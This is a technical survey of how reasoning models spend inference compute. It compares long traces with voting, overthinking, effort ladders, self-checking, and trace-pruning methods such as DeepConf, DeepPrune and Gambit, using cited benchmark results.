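When a model tries an approach, drops it and tries another within one trace, it is searching a tree of partial solutions without a separate scorer or a program to track the branches. It writes each candidate, its assessment and any decision to backtrack as ordinary text. Abandoned branches use tokens, but the model can still read them, so a later attempt can reuse a result from a failed one, which isn't possible across separate traces.

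Researchers have begun to reconstruct search trees from the text of reasoning traces. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play 1,404 games of four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, GPT-5 read each of 9,696 traces and listed the moves the model considered, the replies it expected to each, and the moves that would follow.

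The models looked at most 1.78 moves ahead on average, while earlier research estimates that human players look four to six moves ahead. Models that considered more first moves won more games, and after controlling for breadth, depth did not help predict wins. Chen and colleagues also found that they could predict a model's chosen move better with a formula that judged each candidate only by the position right after it than with one that used the whole tree. When the two formulas disagreed, the shallow one predicted the chosen move 1,236 times and the full one 512 times. More search did help, since gpt-oss-120b wrote larger trees and won more games at high effort than at medium.

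Bai and colleagues built a similar extractor for their Go problems. It sorts steps into proposing a move, reading out a line of play, judging a position and backtracking, and its labels matched those of human experts 93 to 98% of the time on 300 sampled problems. The method suits board games because every branch is a legal move, while in mathematics it is harder to tell where one branch ends and the next begins.

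For contest mathematics, *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) counts backtracks without rebuilding the tree. Nearly every AIME trace contains at least one, so timing is more informative than whether a trace backtracks at all. With a middling threshold for what counts as a backtrack, the first one on AIME 2024 came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. In the last stretch of the trace, the backtracking rate was 4 to 5% for correct traces and 21 to 25% for wrong ones. Most correct traces have settled on an approach by then, while many wrong ones are still switching.

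### Equal tokens, one trace or many

Some problems can't be solved reliably with any number of short traces. Suppose the question is whether a random string of 100 zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. A trace that stops after 50 digits is right half the time, and so is a vote among a thousand such traces. A single trace twice as long can be right every time because it can read all 100 digits.

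*Let Me Think!* (2025) describes the advantage of one long chain of thought over several short ones as exponential. This can happen when, for example, an answer depends on ten two-way choices that a short chain can only guess, so that on average one short chain in 1,024 gets them all right. Each further choice doubles the number of short chains needed but adds only a few lines to a chain long enough to work the choices out. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a comparison at equal token counts on tasks that require many simple steps in a row. At each turn, Gemma 3 either gave one answer with a chain of thought or used the same number of tokens to vote over direct answers. Voting was slightly better than a single direct answer, but the chain of thought gave a much larger improvement.

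Contest problems are different, because a typical trace already has room to reach an answer. Separate traces help there because they fail independently, and they also run in parallel. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared the two uses of tokens on GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024, using models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on its output. At 16,000 thinking tokens per problem, a majority vote over several traces was up to 22% more accurate than one trace repeatedly extended with "Wait".

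The single trace was a weak baseline, though. On GSM8K, a small distilled model's accuracy rose from 82.2% at 385 thinking tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. Forcing the trace to about 16,000 tokens had lowered its accuracy 17 points from its peak, so a vote that only matched the peak would have won easily. The experiment shows that repeating "Wait" is a bad way to use 16,000 tokens, but it doesn't show how voting compares with a trace that runs long because the problem needs it.

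Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a toy model. Answers lie on a number line, the model's answers follow a bell curve with variance σ², and the reward is another bell curve, with variance ρ², centred a distance d away. The average reward is

1/√(2π(σ² + ρ²)) × exp(−d² / (2(σ² + ρ²)))

which is highest when σ² + ρ² = d². If the model's answers are centred far from the target, more spread helps up to that point and hurts beyond it. If they are already close, more spread only hurts. Ghosal and colleagues measured the spread of answers after each "Wait" and found that it did grow, steeply at the end. They conclude that the early gains are an illusion produced by randomness. That seems too strong, because mathematics answers get no partial credit for being near the target, and the rise to 87.3% is a real gain on the benchmark whatever its cause.

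It is fairer to compare parallel traces with a method that repeatedly improves one solution. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) does this on AIME 2024 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In sequential refinement, each call rewrites the previous solution. In the parallel version, several calls write drafts at once, and the program condenses them before another call refines the result. With 442,000 total tokens per method, the paper reports 90.4% accuracy for refinement and 90.6% for parallel drafts, a gap far smaller than one problem. The parallel version was much quicker because its longest chain of dependent calls was 172,000 tokens instead of 442,000.

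Parallel drafts look better when methods are matched only on the longest chain of tokens they generate in sequence. With 49,000 tokens in that chain, o3-mini scored 76.9% with one long chain of thought, 81.5% with refinement and 86.7% with parallel drafts. But the drafts used more tokens overall, so these figures reflect accuracy for a given waiting time more than accuracy per token.

With the same number of solutions per method, up to eight on AIME 2025, parallel solutions with a vote scored higher than sequential refinement, even though each refinement round has access to everything before it. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reported this result and tested three explanations for it.

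The sequential method was less accurate mainly because its solutions lacked variety. With earlier solutions in view, models wrote much shorter reasoning and often repeated themselves. On an AIME problem about triples of whole numbers whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷, Qwen3-14B assumed that cubes spread evenly over the possible remainders. It gave 147 instead of the correct 735 in its seventh solution, and again, in nearly the same words, in its eighth. Voting does not explain the gap, because a vote over the sequential solutions did not raise their accuracy. Longer input does not explain it either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 61 to 63% on programming problems when the prompt was padded with up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code. Later rounds used fewer tokens, so the sequential method probably used fewer in total, and a comparison at equal tokens would be somewhat more favorable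 to it.

In *Parallel-Probe*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) stored 128 traces per problem and forced an answer from each one every 500 tokens, so they could compute the vote for different numbers and lengths of traces. They tested Qwen3-0.6B on AIME 2024 with total budgets from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. At a fixed budget, accuracy varied a good deal with how the tokens were split between more traces and longer ones, and neither the most traces nor the longest was always best.

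They also found that the eventual majority answer first took the lead, on average, 31% of the way through the longest trace. Much of the remaining computation went to a few very long traces that did not change the majority answer. Stopping every trace once the majority answer had stayed the same for several checks, and dropping traces whose answers kept differing from it, saved 22% of the tokens for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy over three contests was 23.3%, compared with 22.8% for an ordinary vote over 64 traces.

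### When longer traces are worse

Long traces are wrong more often than short ones. *Know When to Stop* (2026) sorts 960 AIME 2024 traces from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model by length and finds that accuracy falls sharply from the shortest fifth to the longest. This is weak evidence that length itself causes errors, because hard problems produce long traces.

*Don't Overthink it* (2025) removes this difficulty by comparing traces for the same question. On mathematics, the shortest trace was more accurate than a random one by 2.2 to 15.7 points, depending on the model and benchmark. Across all benchmarks, the longest was less accurate by 5.4 to 18.8 points. But a trace may be long because it went wrong early and never recovered, in which case cutting it short would only produce the wrong answer sooner. Length is still a useful score and takes no extra computation. A program can start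 several traces together, return the first to finish and cancel the rest.

Measuring harm from length itself requires stopping the same trace at many points. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) does this for six models, sampling 16 answers after every 256 tokens of thinking. Depending on the model, 41% to 74% of the thinking came after accuracy had peaked, and final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 points below the peak. On MATH, almost 79% of the thinking came after the peak and accuracy fell only 1.8 points, so most of the thinking was wasted but did little harm. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell 17 points.

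These losses are probably overestimated. The average trace had 8,281 thinking tokens, or about 32 stopping points. If a trace's true accuracy were 50% throughout, the highest of 32 measurements, each based on 16 answers, would typically be about 75%, and the later ones would look like a decline. A real program also can't identify the peak. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) similarly reports that each problem has a best range of lengths, beyond which accuracy is much lower. It adds that strict token limits save a lot of computation and reduce accuracy only slightly.

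Problem size sets a further limit. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters four tasks of adjustable size n, such as adding n numbers. They fitted the chance of success with

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−n/ν)

where p₀ is the chance for the smallest problems, p∞ is the level that remains for very large ones, and ν sets how fast accuracy falls. For addition, ν was 26 in the smallest model and 364 in the largest, and doubling the parameters multiplied it by about 1.6.

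Because accuracy decays exponentially with problem length, drawing more traces becomes inefficient on longer problems. If p∞ is near zero and p₀ near one, the smallest model needs about 44 traces per correct answer when adding 100 numbers and about 1,950 when adding 200. But correct traces grew slowly. On the task of finding the element at a given position in a list, doubling the list made them only 1.43 to 1.48 times as long. Larger models' correct traces were not noticeably shorter.

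### Higher effort and lost problems

Sun and colleagues asked whether raising a model's effort level can make it fail problems it solved at a lower level. On GPQA, they counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. Moving the open-weight model Inkling from low to medium effort gained 21 questions and lost 5. The losses were more visible on agent tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at "high" effort and 73 at "xhigh", losing eight and gaining five.

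Chance alone can produce such losses. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time at both effort levels, four attempts at either level have a 59% chance of including a correct answer. The question will therefore appear solved at low effort but not at medium 24% of the time (0.59 × 0.41). In repeated runs on other agent tasks, Sun and colleagues found reversals about as often as chance would predict, and they don't claim that higher effort lowers any problem's true success rate.

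The extra cost of high effort is more certain. On problems that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Sun and colleagues therefore tested a ladder, which starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if a check finds the first answer wrong. If the low-effort attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the high-effort attempt costs C, the ladder costs c + (1 − p)C on average. This is cheaper than always using the highest effort when c < pC. The median saving was 25% on AIME 2026 and 42% on GPQA.

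The ladder matched or beat the highest effort on every benchmark. This was almost guaranteed, because with a reliable check the ladder succeeds whenever either attempt does. For an AIME problem, the only wholly reliable check is the answer key, so the ladder's accuracy is a form of coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves.

### A longer first attempt or a second look

Without an answer key, a program can ask the model to check its own answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the resulting change in accuracy as

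change = (1 − p) × r − p × d

where p is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that the check repairs, and d is the share of right answers that it spoils. Checking helps only if p is below r/(r + d).

*Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compares checking an answer with allowing a longer first attempt, using Qwen3-4B. The first attempt was limited to 4,096 tokens. The model could then check its answer in at least two ways, for example by substituting it into the equations, and change it if a check failed. The paper's system, SEVRA, uses a small trained classifier to predict which answers a check would repair, and checks only those. The paper also tests a simpler alternative, raising the first attempt's limit to 8,192 tokens and skipping the check.

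| Method | MATH500 accuracy | Tokens per problem | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, limit 4,096 | 59.0% | 4,313 | 93.4% | 1,180 |
| Check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 93.4% | 2,932 |
| Check selected answers (SEVRA) | 76.3% | 7,104 | 94.5% | 1,335 |
| First attempt, limit 8,192 | 76.0% | 5,124 | 94.5% | 1,157 |

On MATH500, checking every answer corrected about 46% of the wrong ones and made about 4% of the right ones wrong. By the formula, checking would therefore help any model whose first-attempt accuracy is below about 92%. On GSM8K, it corrected 19% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the right ones wrong, and the two effects cancelled at 93.4% accuracy. SEVRA reduced the share of MATH500 answers changed from right to wrong, from 2.2% to 1.0%.

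But the longer first attempt matched SEVRA's accuracy with 28% fewer tokens on MATH500 and 13% fewer on GSM8K. Many of the short attempts failed because they ran out of tokens, and letting a trace finish takes fewer tokens than starting a second call to repair it. On GSM8K the higher limit used slightly fewer tokens than the lower one, because unfinished attempts needed an extra call to extract an answer. Dip and colleagues recommend tuning the first limit before adding any check.

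Yang and colleagues compared revision with extra attempts on 60 hard mathematics problems and measured the cost in dollars. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76.7% with one attempt at 5.1 cents. Adding a critique and revision raised this to 80.0% at 9.6 cents, while making three attempts and using the same model as judge raised it to 86.7% at 17.6 cents. Revision therefore gained 0.7 points per extra cent, and extra attempts gained 0.8. With Qwen3-Next-80B, each method solved one fewer problem than a single attempt. One run on 60 problems is not enough to rank the two methods.

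### Past the lengths used in training

Much of the evidence for overthinking comes from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and it is unclear whether it applies to newer models. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman 2026, Forethought) distinguishes between increasing compute within the amount a model used per task in training and increasing it beyond that amount, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation". For example, a model trained on chains of up to 100,000 tokens extrapolates if it keeps improving at a million.

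Tillman sets the boundary N so that 99% of training compute went to tasks using no more than N each, which keeps a single outlier from determining the boundary. The ceiling of extrapolation is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising, and the slope is the gain beyond N as a fraction of the gain the earlier trend predicts. For example, if accuracy rose five points with each doubling up to N, then five points in total between N and 4N, where the trend predicts ten, the slope is 0.5. If accuracy stops rising at 4N, the ceiling is 4.

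Tillman thinks o1 and R1 could not extrapolate in this way, and that labs have begun to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. If so, the collapse at 16,000 tokens in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment may be a limit of one generation of training. Outsiders can't easily test this because they don't know how much compute each training task used.

Higher effort does help some newer models on larger problems. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 on questions about who stands in front of whom, in chains of growing length. Low effort was 20.6 points more accurate than no reasoning. Medium and high effort stayed nearly perfect up to a size of 1,024, where low effort had become unreliable. At 2,048, high effort was right on 94% of the original questions but only 65% of equivalent restatements, although no trace ran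 out of tokens.

### Traces that read one another

Traces can also run in parallel and exchange results before they finish. Multi-agent debate, which did no better than voting in the equal-budget tests of *Reasoning in Token Economies*, works this way. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many independent traces the same tokens would pay for. With K agents, T rounds and each agent reading the others' latest messages, the number is

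KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

where r is the written share of a trace's tokens, leaving out the prompt. Five agents debating for two rounds with r = 0.8 use as many tokens as 26 independent traces.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed 14 model-benchmark pairs from another study, in which a single run averaged 67.0% accuracy and a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%. A vote over the five agents' first answers, before any debate, averaged 74.7% and used fewer tokens than the debate. In a new experiment on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, debate scored 1.5 points below voting at equal tokens. Debate is only another way to use computation here, because all the agents read the same problem and their messages contain no evidence that any of them lacks.

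Agents that can learn something new by acting have more to tell one another. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, ran copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 small games whose rules an agent has to discover by playing. The agents shared a log of findings and failures. Teams of five cleared a whole game in 8.0% of attempts, while the best of five independent agents did so in 2.2%. Matching the team took 33 independent agents and 4.9 times as many tokens. Teams also solved, 65% of the time, one game that no agent had solved in 64 solo attempts.

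Independent agents did better at small budgets, below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, because coordination uses tokens before it improves results. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Clearing a level in a game proves that an idea works, so the other agents can safely adopt it, but a half-finished command-line job doesn't show whether the idea behind it works. Most contest mathematics is like the command-line job because nothing confirms the intermediate steps. Proofs in Lean are closer to the games because software checks each lemma.

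## Abandoning weak traces with a threshold

A vote over 64 traces requires generating all 64 in full, including those that go wrong early. Threshold pruning tries to stop such traces before they finish. The program starts many traces in parallel, pauses them partway, and has a scorer rate each one. It abandons any trace whose score falls below a cut-off, then either uses fewer tokens overall or starts new traces with the tokens saved. At the end it picks an answer from the finished traces, usually by a vote.

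The simplest threshold is a fixed number, such as 0.4. But scores run higher on some problems than on others, so a fixed threshold may drop nearly every trace on a hard problem and none on an easy one. A percentile threshold, such as the lowest quarter, adapts to the problem, but it drops a quarter of the traces even when all of them are right. With a warm-up threshold, the program lets a few traces run to the end and uses their scores to set the threshold for the rest. The warm-up traces save no tokens, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the typical scores for that problem.

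### The arithmetic of one check

Suppose 64 traces would each run to 10,000 tokens and 30% of them would reach the right answer. The program checks every trace at 2,000 tokens and drops 60% of the wrong ones and 15% of the correct ones. That removes about 27 wrong traces and 3 correct ones. Stopping each one saves 8,000 tokens, so total token use falls by 37%.

| Method | Tokens | Correct traces finished | Wrong traces finished | Correct share |
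|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 traces, no pruning | 640,000 | 19.2 | 44.8 | 30% |
| 64 traces, pruned | 402,000 | 16.3 | 17.9 | 48% |
| 40 traces, no pruning | 400,000 | 12.0 | 28.0 | 30% |
| 64 traces, same number dropped at random | 402,000 | 10.3 | 24.0 | 30% |

A fair comparison for the pruned pool is a vote over 40 unpruned traces, which uses the same number of tokens. The pruned pool has 16 correct traces instead of 12, and far fewer wrong ones. Pruning can also change which answer wins the vote. In the earlier case, where 30% of traces are correct and 45% share one mistake, a vote over 40 unpruned traces is right about 13% of the time. The pruned vote is right about 82% of the time if the rule drops every kind of wrong trace equally often.

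The score in the last row gives no information about whether a trace is correct. The program drops the same number of traces, but the share of finished traces that are correct stays at 30%, and the 30 abandoned traces have used 60,000 tokens, enough for six complete ones. Drawing 40 traces and finishing them all would have produced more correct traces for the same number of tokens. Pruning finishes more correct traces per token than plain sampling only if the share of correct traces it keeps is larger than the share of tokens it uses. It uses 63% of the tokens with either score, but keeps 85% of the correct traces with the useful score and 53% with the uninformative one.

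Suppose only one of the 64 traces is correct. Pruning with the useful score keeps it 85% of the time, and pruning with the useless score keeps it 53% of the time. A program that ran 40 of the 64 traces to the end would include it 63% of the time. If correct solutions to this problem look hesitant and the rule drops 60% of them, the correct trace survives 40% of the time. A plain vote would usually miss it anyway, since one trace rarely wins. The loss matters to a program with a checker good enough to recognise a lone correct trace, because pruning may remove that trace before it can be checked.

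### DeepConf

DeepConf needs no separate scorer, because it uses the generating model's own probabilities. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, define the confidence at one position from the k most probable next tokens:

C = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ) / k

C is high when the model is sure. If the top three tokens have probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, C is 3.1, because the logarithms of the two small probabilities are large and negative, and the minus sign makes them positive. With probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, C is 1.1.

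The program averages C over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and abandons a trace as soon as the average drops below the cut-off. A whole-trace average could hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down, and it isn't available until the trace ends. To set the cut-off, the program runs 16 warm-up traces to completion and records each one's lowest window average. The strict version, DeepConf-low, sets the cut-off so that only the best 10% of the warm-up traces would have passed, and the lenient version, DeepConf-high, sets it so that 90% would have. The finished traces then vote, weighted by confidence. The program stops sampling new traces when one answer holds 95% of the weight or when it reaches 512 traces.

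The strict cut-off is based on ten per cent of 16 warm-up traces, which is only one or two. But when Fu and colleagues used 8 or 32 warm-up traces instead, accuracy usually changed by less than a percentage point.

The baseline is a majority vote over 512 complete traces. The table has results on AIME and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). DeepSeek-8B is a Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

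| Model and contest | Vote of 512 | DeepConf-high | Tokens saved | DeepConf-low | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.0% | 56.0% | 97.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 93.0% | 32.0% | 92.0% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 59.0% | 92.5% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 70.0% | 23.5% | 77.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.2% | 33.7% | 80.2% | 52.9% |
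| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.5% | 82.8% | 28.1% | 78.1% | 52.7% |

The strict version cut tokens by up to 84.7%. Accuracy rose by nearly eight points for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT but fell by more than four for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, where many of the most confident traces were wrong. Results were also mixed when Fu and colleagues filtered finished traces across 20 pairings of model and contest. Keeping only the most confident 10% raised accuracy in 12 pairings, by up to 9.4 points, and lowered it in 8, by up to 4.7.

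For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, nearly all of DeepConf-high's token saving and about half of DeepConf-low's come from ending votes early rather than from abandoning traces. The 512-trace vote used 200 million tokens over the 30 problems. DeepConf-high's lenient pruning alone reduced that to 194 million, a saving of 3%, and ending votes early reduced it further to 88 million. DeepConf-low's strict pruning alone reduced the total to 140 million, and ending votes early reduced it to 66 million. A plain vote could also stop early, but Fu and colleagues compare DeepConf with a vote that always draws all 512 traces.

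That baseline is also far past the point where extra traces help much. With the stopping rule off, strict DeepConf scored 87.9% on the same contest with a cap of 32 traces, using 10.5 million tokens. With a cap of 512, it scored 89.5% using 140 million, a gain of about half a problem for 13 times the tokens. Plain voting peaked at 87.8% with fewer traces and fell to about 85% at 512, so part of DeepConf's lead over voting at 512 traces comes from that decline.

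Fu and colleagues also report 99.9% on AIME 2025 for GPT-OSS-120B, but they filtered 512 finished traces by confidence over the last 2,048 tokens, which saves no tokens. Confidence predicts correctness fairly well near the end of a trace but is almost useless near the start. Keeping the 10% of traces that were most confident over their first tenth gave an average accuracy of 81.9% across 23 pairings of model and benchmark, below the 83.0% of an ordinary vote. The same filter on the last tenth gave 84.6%. This is a problem for any pruning rule, because pruning can save the most tokens early in a trace, when the score is least informative.

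DeepConf still uses far more tokens than a single attempt because many traces run to the end, as *Inference-Time Chain-of-Thought Pruning with Latent Informativeness Signals* (2025) points out. In the 84.7% case, it raised accuracy from 91.8% with one trace to 97.9%, but used about 1.6 million tokens per problem, the equivalent of 78 complete traces.

### Dropping duplicates

A program can also abandon traces because they are redundant. In *DeepPrune*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2025) drew 16 traces per problem from each of four reasoning models and found that, for most of the models, more than 80% of pairs ended in the same answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter judge model to predict, from the openings of two traces, whether their final answers would match. The best version used each trace up to its 25th "reasoning word", such as "wait" or "thus".

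The judge's score is how often it rates a random matching pair above a random non-matching one, so guessing would score 50%. Comparing the openings by general similarity of meaning scored 58%, an untrained language model scored 66%, and the trained judge scored between 71% and 87%, depending on the set-up. Part of the trained judge's score may come from recognising easy problems, where nearly all pairs match.

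DeepPrune then sorts the unfinished traces into clusters. It compares each trace with up to 20 members of every existing cluster and puts it in the most similar one, or starts a new cluster if the similarity is below 0.5. It completes at most 20 traces from the largest cluster and takes a vote among their answers. If every trace is alone in its cluster, DeepPrune treats this as a failure of the judge and completes 32 random traces.

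DeepPrune holds the vote early, using predicted answers, and spends the remaining tokens on the largest cluster of traces. This is a strange way to remove duplicates, since it keeps the biggest group of them, but agreement between traces is the evidence in a vote. If the correct answer is in a smaller cluster, it is lost.

| Model and benchmark | Vote of 512 | DeepPrune | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
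| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 91.6% |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 66.2% | 63.1% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.0% | 90.0% | 91.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 79.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2025 | 90.0% | 93.3% | 82.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA | 70.7% | 68.7% | 52.5% |

The savings range from 52.5% to 91.6%. The largest drop in accuracy is 3.3 points, or one problem, for GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2024. The other AIME results change by at most one problem, except for a three-problem gain for Qwen3-32B. On GPQA, which has more questions, DeepSeek-8B lost 3.1 points.

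On AIME, DeepPrune used as many tokens as 43 to 105 complete traces would. The fair comparison is with a vote over that many traces, which might have been about as accurate, since voting accuracy often flattens around that size. Tu and colleagues compared DeepPrune only with the 512-trace vote and with DeepConf, whose numbers they copied from Fu and colleagues. For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2024, the 512-trace vote used 557 million tokens in Fu and colleagues' paper and 205 million in Tu and colleagues', so the two papers' percentage savings for that model aren't comparable.

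The clustering threshold matters a lot if the program keeps one trace from every cluster. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, at least one kept trace was correct on 96.7% of problems at a threshold of 0.75, but on only 70% at 0.5. Tu and colleagues also acknowledge that running the judge adds computation. A 4-billion-parameter judge is half the size of an 8-billion-parameter generator.

### Pruning and voting at equal tokens

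*Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency* (Sultan and Astudillo, 2025) does plot the fair baseline. The method pauses all the traces at intervals and lists the distinct tokens across them. It then keeps a small set of traces that together contain every token on the list, preferring traces that the model was confident about and that cover many tokens. The distinct tokens serve as a proxy for distinct ideas that takes little compute to measure.

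The experiments covered five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on MATH500 and 60 AIME problems, starting with 8 to 64 traces. The pruned vote often needed 10 to 35% fewer tokens to match the accuracy of a plain vote that started with the same number of traces. With equal tokens, it usually scored higher than the plain vote. Dropping the same number of traces at random did worse than the full rule in 37 of 40 set-ups, so the signals are informative. Confidence helped more than coverage.

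These savings are much smaller than DeepConf's or DeepPrune's, and I think the baseline explains a good part of the gap. The models also wrote shorter solutions, averaging about 550 to 2,900 tokens, compared with roughly 20,000 for GPT-OSS-120B in the DeepConf experiments, so there was less to cut.

### Confident traces on hard problems

DeepConf assumes that low-confidence traces are more likely to be wrong. Wu and colleagues tested this with the entropy of the next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p, averaged over a trace. Entropy is low when most of the probability falls on one token. On an easy AIME 2025 problem at temperature 1.0, correct traces had clearly lower entropy than wrong ones. On a hard problem, where 2 of 1,024 traces were correct, the correct traces did not have clearly lower entropy. Pooled over the contest, correct traces still had lower entropy at high temperatures, but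 only because most of them came from easy problems. The signal therefore works best on problems where a plain vote already succeeds.

Two correct traces in a thousand can't win a vote, so a voting program loses nothing by dropping them. Two are also too few to show much about what correct traces look like. Abandoning traces hurts the vote on problems of medium difficulty where the confident traces tend to reach the same wrong answer, and Qwen3-8B's loss of accuracy on AIME 2025 looks like an example. Fu and colleagues name confident errors as a key limitation.

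DeepConf scores a trace by its worst window, while Wu and colleagues averaged over the whole trace. This choice made little difference in Fu and colleagues' own comparison, where keeping the top 10% of traces by worst window gave 84.4% accuracy on average and keeping the top 10% by whole-trace confidence gave 83.9%.

A program can also choose at random which traces to keep, instead of applying a fixed cut-off. Red Hat Research Quarterly criticizes search methods guided by a process reward model for dropping any path with a poor score, even when the score is wrong, and describes an alternative based on particle methods. In their standard form, these methods redraw the pool of traces at random, with higher-scored traces more likely to be copied. Suppose the one correct trace among 64 scores 0.3 and the others each score 0.6. A cut-off at 0.4 always removes the correct trace, while redrawing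 64 traces in proportion to their scores keeps at least one copy of it about 40% of the time.

### Gambit: refilling the pool

Pruning can raise the share of correct traces but can't create new ones. *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduced Gambit, which replaces each abandoned trace with a copy of a promising one.

The method keeps 256 traces running. A small network scores each trace at the end of every paragraph, using the model's internal state. Every 200 tokens, the method ranks the traces by average score, abandons the worst 16, and branches the best 16 into two versions each. The copy reuses the stored computation for the shared text, so the program generates only what comes after it. Because early scores are unreliable, a trace can't branch until it has written 12,000 tokens of its own. The method picks the final answer by a vote among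 the finished traces, weighted by score.

The baselines were three pruning methods and a vote over 256 full traces. Slim-SC drops near-duplicate traces, DeepConf ran with its strict cut-off, and STEP drops the lowest-scoring trace whenever GPU memory fills up. The results below are for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with tokens in millions per problem.

| Method | AIME 2025 | Tokens | HMMT 2024 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
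| Vote of 256 | 86.7% | 6.02 | 50.8% | 7.62 |
| Slim-SC | 86.7% | 3.93 | 51.7% | 4.01 |
| DeepConf | 90.0% | 3.27 | 58.3% | 4.28 |
| STEP | 86.7% | 3.96 | 61.7% | 4.02 |
| Gambit | 90.0% | 3.07 | 65.0% | 3.00 |

STEP is the most useful comparison because it uses the same scorer as Gambit, so the difference in results comes from how each method uses the scores. Across 15 pairings of three models and five benchmarks, Gambit was more accurate than STEP in 12 and tied in the other three. The gain averaged 1.4 points and never exceeded 3.3, which is one problem on a 30-problem contest. Gambit also used fewer tokens in 13 of the 15 pairings.

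Gambit didn't beat the baselines in every test, although Yang and colleagues say it "strictly dominates" them. With DeepSeek-8B on GPQA, DeepConf scored 68.7% with 1.68 million tokens, while Gambit scored 68.2% with 2.21 million. With Phi-4 on AIME 2025, Gambit used 27% fewer tokens than STEP but took 28% longer because more of its traces were very long.

One AIME 2025 problem shows how this works. Two diameters at right angles cut a disk into quarters, 25 chords with random endpoints cut it further, and the solver has to work out how many regions this makes on average. The answer is 204. Gambit's best-scoring early branch computed 3 + 25 × 8 = 203 because it left out the one region that exists before any line is drawn. A copy that split off near the end tested the formula with no random chords. The formula gave 3 regions, but two diameters make 4, so the copy added the missing region and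 answered 204, using only 3,649 new tokens. Of the 256 finished traces, 42 answered 204, which narrowly won the weighted vote.

A plain vote over 512 traces used about 13 times as many tokens on this problem and failed, because 90 traces answered 487/3 and 59 answered 637/3, while 34 gave the correct answer, 204. But every AIME answer is a whole number, so a plain vote that discarded fractions would also have returned 204.

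### Ending a vote early

A sampler can also save tokens by not starting new traces once more votes are unlikely to change the result. If the cap is 64 traces and one answer already has 33 votes, the remaining traces cannot change the result. Looser rules stop on strong agreement. If only 80% of the model's traces give a particular answer, the chance of getting it sixteen times in a row is less than 3%, so after such a run further votes would almost never change the result, even if the answer is wrong.

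In Fu and colleagues' test with Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, stopping only on complete agreement cut tokens by 33 to 36% at a cap of 512 traces, with no change in accuracy. Stopping at 85% agreement cut tokens by about 69% and lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points. At a cap of 32 traces, the savings were only 15 to 32%, because the 16 warm-up traces always run. Sultan and Astudillo note that drawing traces in batches and checking after each batch makes the user wait longer.

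Best-of-N needs a different rule, since it depends on one high score and not on agreement. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OptScale*, stop once the pool is large enough to contain a good score with a chosen probability α. If F is the share of traces that score below the target, the number required is

N = log(1 − α) / log F

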